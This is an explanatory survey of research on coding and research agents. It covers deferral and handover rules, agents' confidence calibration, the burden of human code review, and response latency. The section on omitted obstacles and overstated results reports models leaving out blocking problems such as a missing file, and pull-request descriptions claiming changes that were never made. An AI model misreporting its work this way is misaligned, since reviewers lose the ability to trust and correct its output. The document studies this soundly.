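P(y) and P(defer) are the probabilities that the model gives to the right answer and to deferring. The term 1[m = y] is 1 if the person got the example right and 0 otherwise. When the person was wrong, the second part of the loss is zero, so the model can lower its loss only by learning the right answer. When the person was right, it can do so either by answering correctly or by deferring. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the loss is consistent, meaning that a flexible enough model with enough data would learn the best deferral rule when there is no penalty for asking. They extend the approach to other penalties, and say that the earlier loss from Madras and colleagues lacks this guarantee.

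They also explain why it can help to train the model and the deferral rule together. In their example, a simple model can only separate cases with a straight line, and no single line fits all the data. Trained alone, the model ends up with a line that fits none of the data well. If a person handles the larger group of cases perfectly, joint training lets the model ignore that group and fit the smaller one. Mozannar and Sontag expect the largest gains when data or model capacity is limited, so a large general-purpose model may benefit less from specializing, though it would still need a good deferral rule.

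The main practical obstacle is data. Each training example must include the case, the right answer and the person's answer, and real records with all three are hard to find. Madras and colleagues used partly synthetic data for that reason, and Mozannar and Sontag simulated the experts in their chest X-ray experiment. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, since people tend to make similar mistakes.

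The shortage of examples is much worse for agents. One example could be a day's work, and nobody has a thousand records of how well a particular researcher handles the tasks an agent might hand back. Developers can more easily give an agent a fixed threshold, as in Chow's theory, though this doesn't account for the person's strengths.

### Deferring during a long task

A melanoma classifier makes one decision per patient. An agent can hand over at any point in a task, and the cost changes as it works. A more suitable rule is to hand over when

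c + T(s) < K(s)

where s is the current state of the work and c is the cost of the interruption. T(s) is the time the person would need to finish from that state, including any undoing. K(s) is the expected cost to the person if the agent continues, including waiting and later repairs.

Suppose a researcher is waiting while an agent tries to install an old software library. Each attempt takes ten minutes, and taking over would take the researcher 25 minutes. Another attempt is worthwhile only if it has more than a 10/25, or 40%, chance of success. Each failure suggests that the problem is hard, so the chance might fall from 50% on the first attempt to 30% on the second and 10% on the third. In that case, the agent should try once and hand over if it fails. If the researcher has other work to do in the meantime, each attempt wastes less of their time and the agent can reasonably make more.

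*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) treats the decision as an optimal-stopping problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses whether to stop or continue based on a running estimate of whether it will eventually succeed. A simple instruction can approximate this. In a paper-reproduction trial, Nadgir and colleagues told an agent to stop if it was still stuck after two or three attempts to fix the same error.

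An early handover is often easier because there is less to undo. If an agent renaming a data column in 12 files stops after six, the researcher takes over a project that doesn't run. If it had stopped before the first edit, the project would still have worked. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the general point that deferral can recover the most value before the agent commits to a course of action, and may recover less as side effects build up. An agent can make a later handover easier by working on a copy or saving a working version before each risky step.

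Questions also interrupt people, and much of the thinking about this predates language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read an email when the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability, LookOut filled in an appointment, asked the user or did nothing.

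The same calculation works for a coding agent. Suppose an agent is fixing a data-loading script and finds the same fault in a second script that nobody mentioned. Let p be the probability that the researcher wants the second script fixed too, and score the outcomes from 0 to 1:

| Action | Researcher wants the fix | Researcher doesn't want it | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix it | 1 | 0 | p |
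| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Leave it | 0.2 | 1 | 1 − 0.8p |

The agent should leave the script alone if p is below 25%, ask if p is between 25% and 80%, and fix it if p is above 80%. A question is more disruptive when the researcher is concentrating on something else, so asking might then be worth only 0.6. In that case, the agent should ask only if p is between 50% and 60%, and otherwise decide without asking.

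Horvitz found that people took longer to accept scheduling help when an email was longer, so his program, LookOut, waited longer before offering it. He also recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly when the program is uncertain. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and let the user continue from there. A coding agent could hand back a confirmed diagnosis and a failing test instead of a speculative repair.

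Some people have only a limited amount of attention to give, however much each question requires. If a researcher has 100 results from an agent and time to check only ten, the agent has to pick out the ten most likely to be wrong.

### Stated confidence doesn't identify the failures

Two properties of an agent's confidence matter when deciding whether to hand work back to a person. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the agent is right. Discrimination is whether the agent gives higher confidence to its successes than to its failures. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help people choose which results to check. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that an agent with poor calibration but good discrimination can still be useful, because a team can accept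 the most confident half of its results and send the rest to people for review.

Nadgir and colleagues measured agents' accuracy and confidence on CORE-Bench v1.1, a corrected, 39-task version of the test. They ran five agents five more times each, using OpenAI models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and asked for a confidence rating at the end of each run. The agents passed 93% of the time, but their average confidence was only 32.1%. No agent's ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better than random guessing. Confidence fell as the number of failed commands rose, but that number did not correlate with success.

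If an agent with this success rate handed back 68 of every 100 results at random, the person would receive about 63 correct results and five wrong ones, and two other wrong results would still get through. The discrimination estimates are imprecise because agents that pass 93% of the time produce few failures to study, but this can't explain a gap as large as the one between 93% and 32.1%.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found the opposite calibration error on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding test. After an agent wrote a patch, a second agent using the same model inspected it without running tests and estimated the chance that it was correct. The last column below gives the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen incorrect one; guessing would give 50%.

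| Test and model | Success rate | Average confidence | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench v1.1, five agents | 93% | 32% | No better than guessing |
| SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 58% |
| SWE-bench Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 51% |
| SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 55% |

Agents were too cautious on a test they had nearly mastered and too confident on one they mostly failed, so these results don't show a general tendency either way. The two studies also asked for confidence in different ways. The agents' weak ability to tell their successes from their failures is a more serious problem than either error. A developer who knows an agent's record can correct its average confidence, and an ordinary statistical adjustment reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error to about one percentage point. But this kind of adjustment keeps the estimates in the same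 order, so it doesn't make the failures any easier to find.

Falling confidence during a task didn't reliably predict failure either. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a task to 17% at three quarters, but it fell slightly more on tasks that succeeded than on tasks that failed. Stopping whenever confidence dropped would have ended many tasks that went on to succeed. Gemini 3 Pro was a partial exception, as its ability to distinguish successes from failures rose from 49% at the first quarter to 64% at the halfway point.

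For all three models, estimates made before any work began ranked tasks slightly better than estimates of the finished patch, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch makes the reviewing model more confident and leads it to give less weight to the task's difficulty. If the pattern is real, it is useful, because handing over a task before work starts also wastes the least effort.

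Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs helped some models. On one task, the ordinary reviewer gave a small patch an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% after finding that a later function would still leave out the new field, and the patch did fail. The instruction improved Claude Opus 4.5's discrimination between correct and incorrect patches from 55% to 64%, but it lowered all of GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates about equally.

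People can't rely on an agent's tone to tell when it is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), which tested language models on questions, hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%. But 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge, so a reader who checked only the hedged answers would miss most of the errors.

An agent's actions may predict its success better than the confidence it reports. On CORE-Bench, the agent succeeded in 95% of runs where it found the cause of a problem and fixed it directly, but in 68% of runs where it abandoned the paper's code and wrote its own version. The gap was about the same on the 26 tasks where Nadgir and colleagues saw both approaches, so task difficulty doesn't fully explain it. An agent could therefore check with the person before starting a rewrite. Nadgir and colleagues didn't test this rule, but the start of a rewrite is easy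 to detect.

### How often deployed agents stop

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the largest set of figures from real use, based on about 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. This suggests that the agent's stops are somewhat related to task difficulty, unlike the confidence ratings on CORE-Bench.

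Agents most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). They also stopped to gather test results or diagnostic information (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), ask for missing passwords or access (12%), and request approval (11%). Better models might avoid many of the diagnostic stops, but an agent that needs permission has to stop however capable it is.

New users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. With experience, people seem to have moved from checking every step to watching for problems. They interrupted to supply technical context or corrections 32% of the time, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much 17% of the time. Some of that 17% could have been avoided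 if the agent had been better at recognizing when it was stuck.

Baumann and colleagues report a less favorable result from their study of open-source developers, where agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification. Both findings can be true. People interrupt only a small share of turns, so an agent can ask more often than people interrupt it and still ask rarely. The studies also cover different users and agents.

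Neither source shows whether the agents stopped at the right times. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as a planning mode could affect the numbers. Claude also did the classifying, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the sessions by hand. To judge whether a stop was right, a tester could copy the project at that point, let one copy of the agent continue without an answer, and compare the results.

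### Training agents to defer

Current models differ widely in how readily they hand over a decision when developers don't tell them how serious a mistake would be. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as whether a hotel guest would cancel a booking, along with a statement of how accurate a simple prediction rule was for similar cases. GPT-5-mini was as likely to hand over the decision as to act when the stated accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano reached that point at 91%. Size and model family didn't predict this threshold, so a team that switches models could get many more handovers or many more errors.

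Telling a model how much worse a wrong action is than a handover can help if the model also reasons before deciding. The researchers told the models that a wrong action was four times as bad as a handover, which means a model should act only when it is at least 75% likely to be right. The small model Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 62% of the time with neither this information nor reasoning, 64% with the information alone, 62% with reasoning alone and 79% with both. GPT-5-mini went from 65% to 87% with both.

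DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that calculated the expected cost of acting. Afterwards, the model made almost no mistakes, even on a kind of decision it hadn't been trained on. But the prompt still supplied the accuracy figure, so the model had mostly learned to do the arithmetic reliably. Without that figure, it made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. A coding agent faces this harder case, since its prompt doesn't state how likely its next patch is to work.

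Another approach is to use a separate model to estimate an agent's chance of success. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) trained a simple statistical model on features of an agent's whole run, including how its confidence signals changed from step to step. The model beat strong alternatives on both calibration and discrimination across eight tests. This supports the idea that a run contains evidence of failure even when the agent's own rating doesn't reflect it. Training such a model requires past runs with known outcomes, which are plentiful for coding tests but scarce for open-ended research.

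Ordinary training may discourage models from asking, stopping or handing back control. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* shows that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, and notes that models can lose calibration in later training. If the reward is a pass/fail test, training favors guessing for the same reason the test does. Developers can reward deferral instead, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* describes work that trains models to choose between answering, asking and abstaining. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. The reward has to account for the person's time, since a model rewarded for every question it asks could learn to ask about everything.

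An agent can also defer to a stronger model before asking a person, as in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*. This could save the person many interruptions over difficult bugs, if the agent can tell which bugs to pass on. The agent would still have to ask the person for passwords, approvals and choices that are theirs to make.

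## Explaining work so that a person can check it

A test harness, the program that runs an autonomous test, can grade a 20-line or a 700-line code change with almost no human effort, but a person who has to answer for the code must read it before accepting it. Two agents with the same success rate can differ widely in review time, the time a person needs to decide whether AI output is acceptable.

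### What makes output slow to review

The human-written reference patches in SWE-bench Verified are short, averaging 13.3 changed lines in 1.2 files according to *SWE-Touch* (2026). Wang and colleagues found that agents' patches are consistently longer. A few extra lines are quick to read, but the reviewer has to work out why each one is there. If an agent adds a check for an empty file, the reviewer has to find out whether that file can ever be empty.

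Surplus length matters more on bigger tasks. In a sample from DeepSWE, a harder test, the reference patches change 730 lines on average. If a reviewer reads 400 lines an hour and the agent writes 50% more lines than the task needs, reading the surplus takes one minute on an average SWE-bench Verified task and 55 minutes on an average DeepSWE task.

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August. The table shows how often developers saw some common problems in the pull requests they reviewed, and whether they saw them more or less often than before AI-assisted coding.

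| Problem | Met at least half the time | More often than before | Less often than before |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| No evidence of adequate testing | 40% | 34% | 34% |
| A poor explanation took extra time to understand | 34% | 42% | 25% |
| Code departed from the project's conventions | 33% | 33% | 34% |
| The description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
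| Code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author couldn't explain a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

Conventions save time because a reviewer can skim code that follows a familiar pattern. Interviewees said that AI often missed the right pattern in old codebases that mix two styles, although the survey found no overall change in this problem.

According to the rows about explanations, pull request descriptions lack context less often than they used to, but developers are less able to explain their changes. AI probably writes many of the fuller descriptions, and some of the people submitting them haven't read the code. One interviewee used to review trusted colleagues' work lightly but now reviews every pull request as closely as an intern's. All these figures come from a single company and rely on developers' memories of how review used to be.

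Test results can shorten a review, but only if the tests check the right thing. Wang and colleagues point out that when an agent writes both the code and its tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence. The person then has to judge both whether the code is sound and whether the tests match what they wanted.

### Verifiability and the time a verdict takes

Wang and colleagues define verifiability as the expected agreement between a reviewer's verdict and the truth:

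V = E[A(s, y)]

Here s is the person's verdict on an output, y is the correct verdict, and A measures how well they agree. If A is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, V is the share of outputs the person judges correctly.

V needs some care with reliable agents. A reviewer who approves everything unread will be right 90% of the time about an agent that succeeds 90% of the time. V also leaves out how long the verdict takes. Adding review time and the cost of missed errors gives the expected time lost per result:

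B = t + (1 − p) · m · D

The review takes time t, the agent's success rate is p, the reviewer misses a share m of the wrong results, and each missed error takes time D to fix later. The table's figures are invented for illustration. In it, the agent succeeds 70% of the time, a missed error takes five hours to fix, and the reviewer accepts all the correct results.

| What the reviewer does | Review time | Errors caught | Verifiability | Time lost per result |
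|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a short change with good evidence | 10 minutes | 80% | 94% | 28 minutes |
| Reads a sprawling change with none | 25 minutes | 60% | 88% | 61 minutes |
| Approves without reading | 0 minutes | 0% | 70% | 90 minutes |

The first two rows differ by only six points of verifiability, but the sprawling change takes more than twice as much time. If a missed error wasted one hour instead of five, approving the sprawling change unread would lose 18 minutes per result, compared with 32 for reading it. When output is hard to check, skipping the check can therefore be the sensible choice. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 47% of developers said that, compared with before AI, they more often fell short of the thoroughness they wanted, and 19% said they fell short less often.

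### Review in 718 firms

The best evidence on how the effort of reviewing work affects a whole organisation comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026). The paper uses data from Jellyfish, which sells analytics on engineering teams. The August version covers about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026.

The firms adopted AI tools at different times, which allowed a staggered difference-in-differences design. When one firm adopts agents in the spring and a similar firm waits until autumn, the change in the first firm over the summer, minus the change in the second, estimates the effect of the agents. This works only if both firms would have changed by about the same amount without the agents. Chen and Stratton argue that they would have, because the timing of adoption depended largely on how long security checks, legal approval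 and small pilots took.

Coding agents raised the number of lines written by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Earlier AI assistants, which suggest code as a person types, had much smaller effects, and only their 9% increase in commits was statistically significant. To measure finished work, Chen and Stratton counted resolved issues in Jira, a program for tracking tasks, since firms usually close an issue once the code is in use. Resolved issues rose slightly but not significantly after firms adopted agents, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. Larger issues could have hidden a gain, but the typical issue doesn't seem to have grown.

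The code was delayed in review. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), a summary of the paper, reports that average review time rose by 49% and comments per pull request by 35%. Reviewers requested changes on about 25% of pull requests, up from 13%.

Together, these averages show roughly where the extra work went. For every 100 pull requests before agents, there were 123 afterwards. The number that needed no changes rose only from 87 to about 92, while the number sent back more than doubled, from 13 to about 31.

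Pull requests didn't get significantly larger, so length alone can't explain the slower reviews. The finding on size is surprising given the long patches on SWE-bench Verified and the complaints in Newman and colleagues' survey. But developers may split an agent's work into several pull requests, and the survey took place after Chen and Stratton's data ended.

Stricter rules may explain some of the increase in requested changes. A junior engineer at one firm told Chen and Stratton that the firm began requiring senior approval for AI-written code after such code caused outages. Reviewers there would have requested more changes even if the code had been no worse than usual.

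Chen and Stratton updated the paper on November 14 with data up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports that the new version covers 655 firms and finds larger gains from agents, with 44% more lines of code and 13.7% more resolved issues, though the latter increase is of borderline significance. Approval now takes 56% longer. Reported bugs did not rise significantly, so reviewers appear to be catching many of the extra faults. Firms can't easily shorten the delay by hiring, since people who already know the code do 83% of the reviews.

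A separate study found a similar drop in gains between writing code and shipping it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covered more than 500,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. According to Pipeline Mag, autonomous agents raised commits by 240%, projects by 80% and releases by 30%.

### Omitted obstacles and overstated results

A reviewer usually reads an agent's report before its code, so an inaccurate report can misdirect the review. OpenAI stated in its November 2026 release notes for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol that, in two tests, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions, which suggests that the models can often recognise an obstacle worth mentioning.

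Suppose a dataset comes in seven files and one won't download, so the agent trains on the other six. The harness passes the run if the agent's curves fall within the 5% tolerance and fails it if they don't, whether or not the agent mentions the missing file. But disclosing the problem matters a great deal to a researcher who plans to compare next month's results with these.

For a similar reason, test scores don't reflect overstated write-ups like those in Epoch AI's October test of research automation. The testers scored each model's training method by running it, so the overstatement had no effect on the result. They also had a human method for comparison, which someone doing new research doesn't have.

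Omissions are often harder to catch than inflated claims. A reader can test an inflated claim, but nothing in the report points to a file that the agent never mentioned. A tester could measure omissions directly by removing a file and checking whether the agent's report mentions the missing file.

Some misreporting is easy to detect. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found that 1.7% of agents' pull requests had descriptions that were seriously inconsistent with the code. Some described changes the agent had never made, and others understated how much it had changed. These pull requests took 3.5 times as long to merge, though this may be because difficult changes are both harder to describe and slower to approve. The paper recommends checking first that the pull request isn't empty, and then whether the description is suspiciously short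 for the amount of code.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

A clear explanation should make output easier to check, but it can also persuade someone to accept a wrong answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with difficult exam problems in math, physics and chemistry. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. Each group of 25 saw different material alongside the answers.

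The acceptance rates below follow from the precision and recall figures in the paper.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| An argument that it is right | 75% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

In the table, an argument in favor of an answer made people accept more wrong answers, but it raised their acceptance of correct ones by more, so their overall accuracy improved from 54% to 58%. This only partly supports Palod and colleagues' conclusion that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so differences of five or six points could easily be chance. Still, people accepted wrong answers least often when they saw both sides, and an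 agent could show a reviewer both sides by adding the best reasons to doubt its result.

Explanations helped much more in an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that people who saw only the AI's answer recovered from its errors 27.5% of the time, compared with 47.5% for people who also saw its explanation. The people who saw the explanation also agreed with correct answers more often. One likely reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to check the argument, so a reader can compare each step with the text, which a high school graduate can't do with a hard physics derivation.

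This fits Fok and Weld's review of earlier research. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarises the review as finding that explanations help only insofar as they let people verify the answer. It also describes five experiments in which people engaged more with an AI's answer when checking it took less effort or the stakes were higher.

People's trust in an explanation is a poor guide to its value. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026), 34 people judged real code changes with help from an AI reviewer. They trusted the fullest explanations most, but agreed with the AI most often when they saw a shorter version. Neither trust nor agreement shows whether their decisions were right.

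For the plot of error against training data, a useful report would include the command that produced it, the number of examples loaded from each file and anything the agent skipped. The researcher could check each of these in a minute or two. A paragraph on why the method was sound would take about as long to read and give the researcher nothing to check. Wang and colleagues suggest fitting the evidence to the task, such as a short note on how a data pipeline treats missing values or a preview of a web page.

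### Whether AI reviewers can take over

Some developers expect AI to spare people the effort of review by checking its own work. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% of whom said their organisations already rely on agents to review code those same agents wrote. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey.

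AI review seems to help with individual changes. In Newman and colleagues' study, 78% of respondents said that it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% that it had made them faster. But those who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of reviews than those who didn't. Overloaded reviewers may be the most likely to turn to AI, so this doesn't show that AI review causes the difficulty. AI review also gives people something else to check, and 89% of those who encountered AI comments checked whether the comments were valid or relevant.

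An AI reviewer may also miss the errors that matter. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a second pass in which GPT-5.5 reviewed its own patches for 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. It fixed eight of the 93 failing patches and broke two that had worked. It also changed 86 of the 405 patches that passed both before and after the review, so a person would have had to read those changes even though they didn't improve the score. The model wasn't allowed to run tests, and a newer or separate reviewer might do considerably better.

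Even a very good AI reviewer needs to know what the person wanted. It can find a crash or a security hole from the code alone, but it can't tell that a feature is unnecessary if only the product manager knows that. This may be why 71% of developers in Newman and colleagues' survey said their own reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent.

### What a machine-checked proof leaves to read

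Formal proof can remove far more of the review. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a small program checks every step, so nobody has to read the proof to know that it is valid, even if it is a million lines long. A person still has to read the specification, which states exactly what the proof establishes.

Mathematics usually supplies a precise specification, because a theorem is already a precise statement. So do some parts of software, including sorting, file formats, communication protocols and compilers (programs that translate code into machine instructions). Even in these areas, a specification can be incomplete. If it requires only that a sorting program's output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

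Most of a research project can't be put into a formal statement that a machine can check. A machine can confirm that no test example appears in the training data, but "this comparison is fair" has no agreed formal meaning. Neither do "this plot answers the researcher's question", "this document is clear" or "this new feature is worth maintaining".

An agent could also draft the specification, but then someone would have to check the draft. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) tested a small version of this task with 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code stating something that should be true at that point, such as that a list isn't empty. The programmers judged 74% of correct assertions accurately but only 49% of incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Poor explanations made them less accurate and more confident.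 A proof therefore saves the most review time when the specification is much shorter than the code and people agreed on it before the agent started, as with a published file format.

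## How response speed changes an assistant's value

A person has to wait for an agent's work before they can check it. Autonomous tests mostly ignore that wait or set a loose limit on it, such as the six days allowed in Kirgis and colleagues' study. Developers therefore have little reason to publish scores for their faster settings. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its leading public model, reports benchmark scores at the model's highest available effort setting unless otherwise noted.

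### What extra computation buys

Most leading models reason in writing before they answer, and users can often choose how much reasoning a model does. More reasoning lets a model try several approaches and check its results. This usually raises its success rate, but the user may have to wait longer.

*GPT-6 Astra*, a page by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, gives figures for all five of the model's effort settings. OpenAI released the model in September 2026 and has since replaced it with GPT-6.2 Astra. The index score combines tests of knowledge work, coding and science. A token is a word or part of a word.

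| Effort setting | Index score | Minutes per task | Seconds to first token of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 3.1 | 3 |
| Medium | 52 | 6.6 | 6 |
| High | 55 | 8.0 | 37 |
| Extra high | 55 | 9.4 | 97 |
| Max | 57 | 19.2 | 200 |

Going from low to medium adds nine points and 3.5 minutes per task, while going from high to max adds two points and 11 minutes. The real waits are longer because Artificial Analysis counts only the time the model spends writing, not the delay before the first token or other overhead.

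More computation doesn't always help. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* reports that the model scored 50 at its second-highest setting and 49 at its highest. Its successor scored 65 but took an average of 45 minutes per task and more than four minutes to produce its first token. O'Shei (2026) reports these figures in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* and concludes that the model is better suited to overnight work than to work done with a person.

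A newer model can be both better and faster. OpenAI estimates that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scores 65.7% at about 75 minutes. But the news site The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 at its highest effort took over 36 minutes per task, about 50% longer than Opus 4.8. Speed and quality trade off most reliably between settings of a single model.

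### What a wait costs

A longer wait matters less if the person can do something else in the meantime. Let W be the wait and s the time a person loses by switching to another job and later picking up the first one again. If they have other useful work and know roughly how long the wait will be, it costs them the smaller of the two:

cost of a wait = min(W, s)

If switching tasks takes three minutes, a person loses 30 seconds to a 30-second wait, but only three minutes to a wait of either ten or 45 minutes. Cutting a wait from two minutes to one therefore saves a minute of the person's time, while cutting it from 45 minutes to 20 saves none. This lost time is the idle time included in the worked model's overhead.

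The formula is too generous to slow models when the person has nothing else to do or needs the result by a deadline. It also assumes that people switch only when it pays. Still, it helps to explain why speed matters so differently in three common ways of working:

| Way of working | Wait | Example | Main cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | Under a second | Code completion while someone types | The suggestion arrives too late to use |
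| Turns | Seconds to minutes | Asking for a fix, then replying | Idle time and lost attention |
| Background jobs | Many minutes or hours | Handing over a set of experiments | Resuming the work, and finding errors late |

### Suggestions while someone types

A code suggestion is useful only if it appears before the developer presses the next key. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023) reports that developers at Meta were happy with delays of 300 to 500 milliseconds but not with delays of more than a second, and that they accepted fewer suggestions as the delay grew.

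*Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring* (Dunay, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta extended its coding tool from suggesting single lines to suggesting blocks of code. The longer suggestions could take over two seconds to appear, so developers often kept typing instead of waiting, and the tool displayed fewer suggestions. The team then made the model respond faster, testing the changes in randomized trials among tens of thousands of engineers. The last group of changes cut the median delay from 2,000 to 750 milliseconds for blocks and from 440 to 280 for single lines. As a result, engineers accepted 16% more characters.

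The share of suggestions that people accept can be a misleading measure of this benefit. After one change cut the median generation time by 29%, engineers saw 26% more suggestions and accepted 17% more in total, but the acceptance rate fell by 1%. Dunay and colleagues suspect that some of the extra suggestions appeared at unpromising moments, such as one keystroke after the engineer had rejected something similar.

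Even at this timescale, a slower suggestion can be better than a faster one. Blocks made up 16% of the suggestions displayed but 42% of the characters accepted, so each block contributed, on average, about 3.8 times as many accepted characters as a single line. Blocks were worth a longer delay as long as they arrived in time. Accepted characters are only a rough guide to time saved, though, since an engineer may soon delete them.

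### Turns of seconds to minutes

Research on how computer response time affects users' work is much older than language models. In a brief for IBM, Doherty and Thadhani (1982) reported that programmers completed about 180 transactions (a command and the computer's reply) an hour when the computer took three seconds to respond, and 371 when it took 0.3 seconds.

Each transaction took 20 seconds at the slower speed and 9.7 at the faster speed. The computer accounted for only 2.7 seconds of that difference. The rest came from the programmers, whose time between commands fell from 17 seconds to 9.4. Doherty and Thadhani's explanation was that people hold a planned sequence of actions in short-term memory, and a delay disrupts it, so they have to work out again what to do next.

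IBM sold computers, so it had an interest in this conclusion, and the brief is careless in places. It describes a rise from 99 to 336 transactions an hour as an increase of 339%, when it is 239%. Programmers may also have used simpler commands when the computer was fast. But the brief also has some evidence on whole sessions. At the US National Institutes of Health, growing demand slowed the average response to four seconds, and the average session lengthened from 32 minutes to 48, though it still had about 90 transactions. The slower replies account for only about five of the 16 extra minutes. Some of the rest may have come from the two batch jobs in a typical session, which probably slowed down as well.

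A few seconds of delay could matter less with a language model than with a 1982 terminal, where commands had predictable results and short replies. A model's answer takes longer to read and may change what the person does next. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* with 240 people recruited online. Each person did three short tasks with GPT-4o, such as writing a slogan or improving an email. The researchers randomly assigned each person a delay of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before every answer began to appear.

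The delay had no significant effect on how many prompts people sent, how often they copied text or how frustrated they felt. But people rated the answers as more thoughtful after the longer waits, even though the same model wrote all of them. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 5.76 after two seconds, 6.09 after nine and 6.11 after 20. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking, and only five people described using the time productively.

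These results don't show that a 20-second delay is harmless in real work. Participants sent about six prompts each, so the longest delay added less than two minutes to a session that typically took 25. They also had less of a train of thought to lose than someone who has spent an hour looking for a bug. Tan and colleagues measured behavior and opinions, not the quality of the finished work. They cite an earlier experiment in which adding half a second to each action in a data exploration tool led people to explore less of the data and make fewer observations.

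People's expectations also seem to affect how they judge a delay. They may find a pause awkward in a conversation even if it would look like careful thought in a chat window. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), people talked with animated characters, and longer delays made them rate the characters as less competent and made them less willing to talk to the characters again.

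According to long-standing design guidelines that Tan and colleagues review, a wait of more than about one second interrupts a person's flow of thought, and attention drifts after about ten. GPT-6 Astra takes 6 seconds to begin its answer at medium effort and 37 at high effort, so raising the setting by one step could lose someone's attention. Waits of this length are too long to concentrate through and too short to fill with other work.

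### When a faster, weaker model wins

A fast model gives the person more chances to correct it. Suppose a researcher wants to improve the layout of a plot and waits at the screen for each attempt. A fast model takes one minute per attempt and has a 40% chance of producing an acceptable plot. A slow model takes ten minutes and has an 80% chance. With either model, the researcher spends two minutes checking the result and writing a correction.

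Under the worked model's rule for repeated attempts, the expected total time is (W + c)/p, where c is the time for checking and correcting and p is the chance of success in each round. The fast model takes (1 + 2)/0.4 = 7.5 minutes on average, and the slow one takes (10 + 2)/0.8 = 15 minutes. In the time it takes to get and review the slow model's first result, the researcher could have completed four rounds with the fast one, with an 87% chance of getting an acceptable plot.

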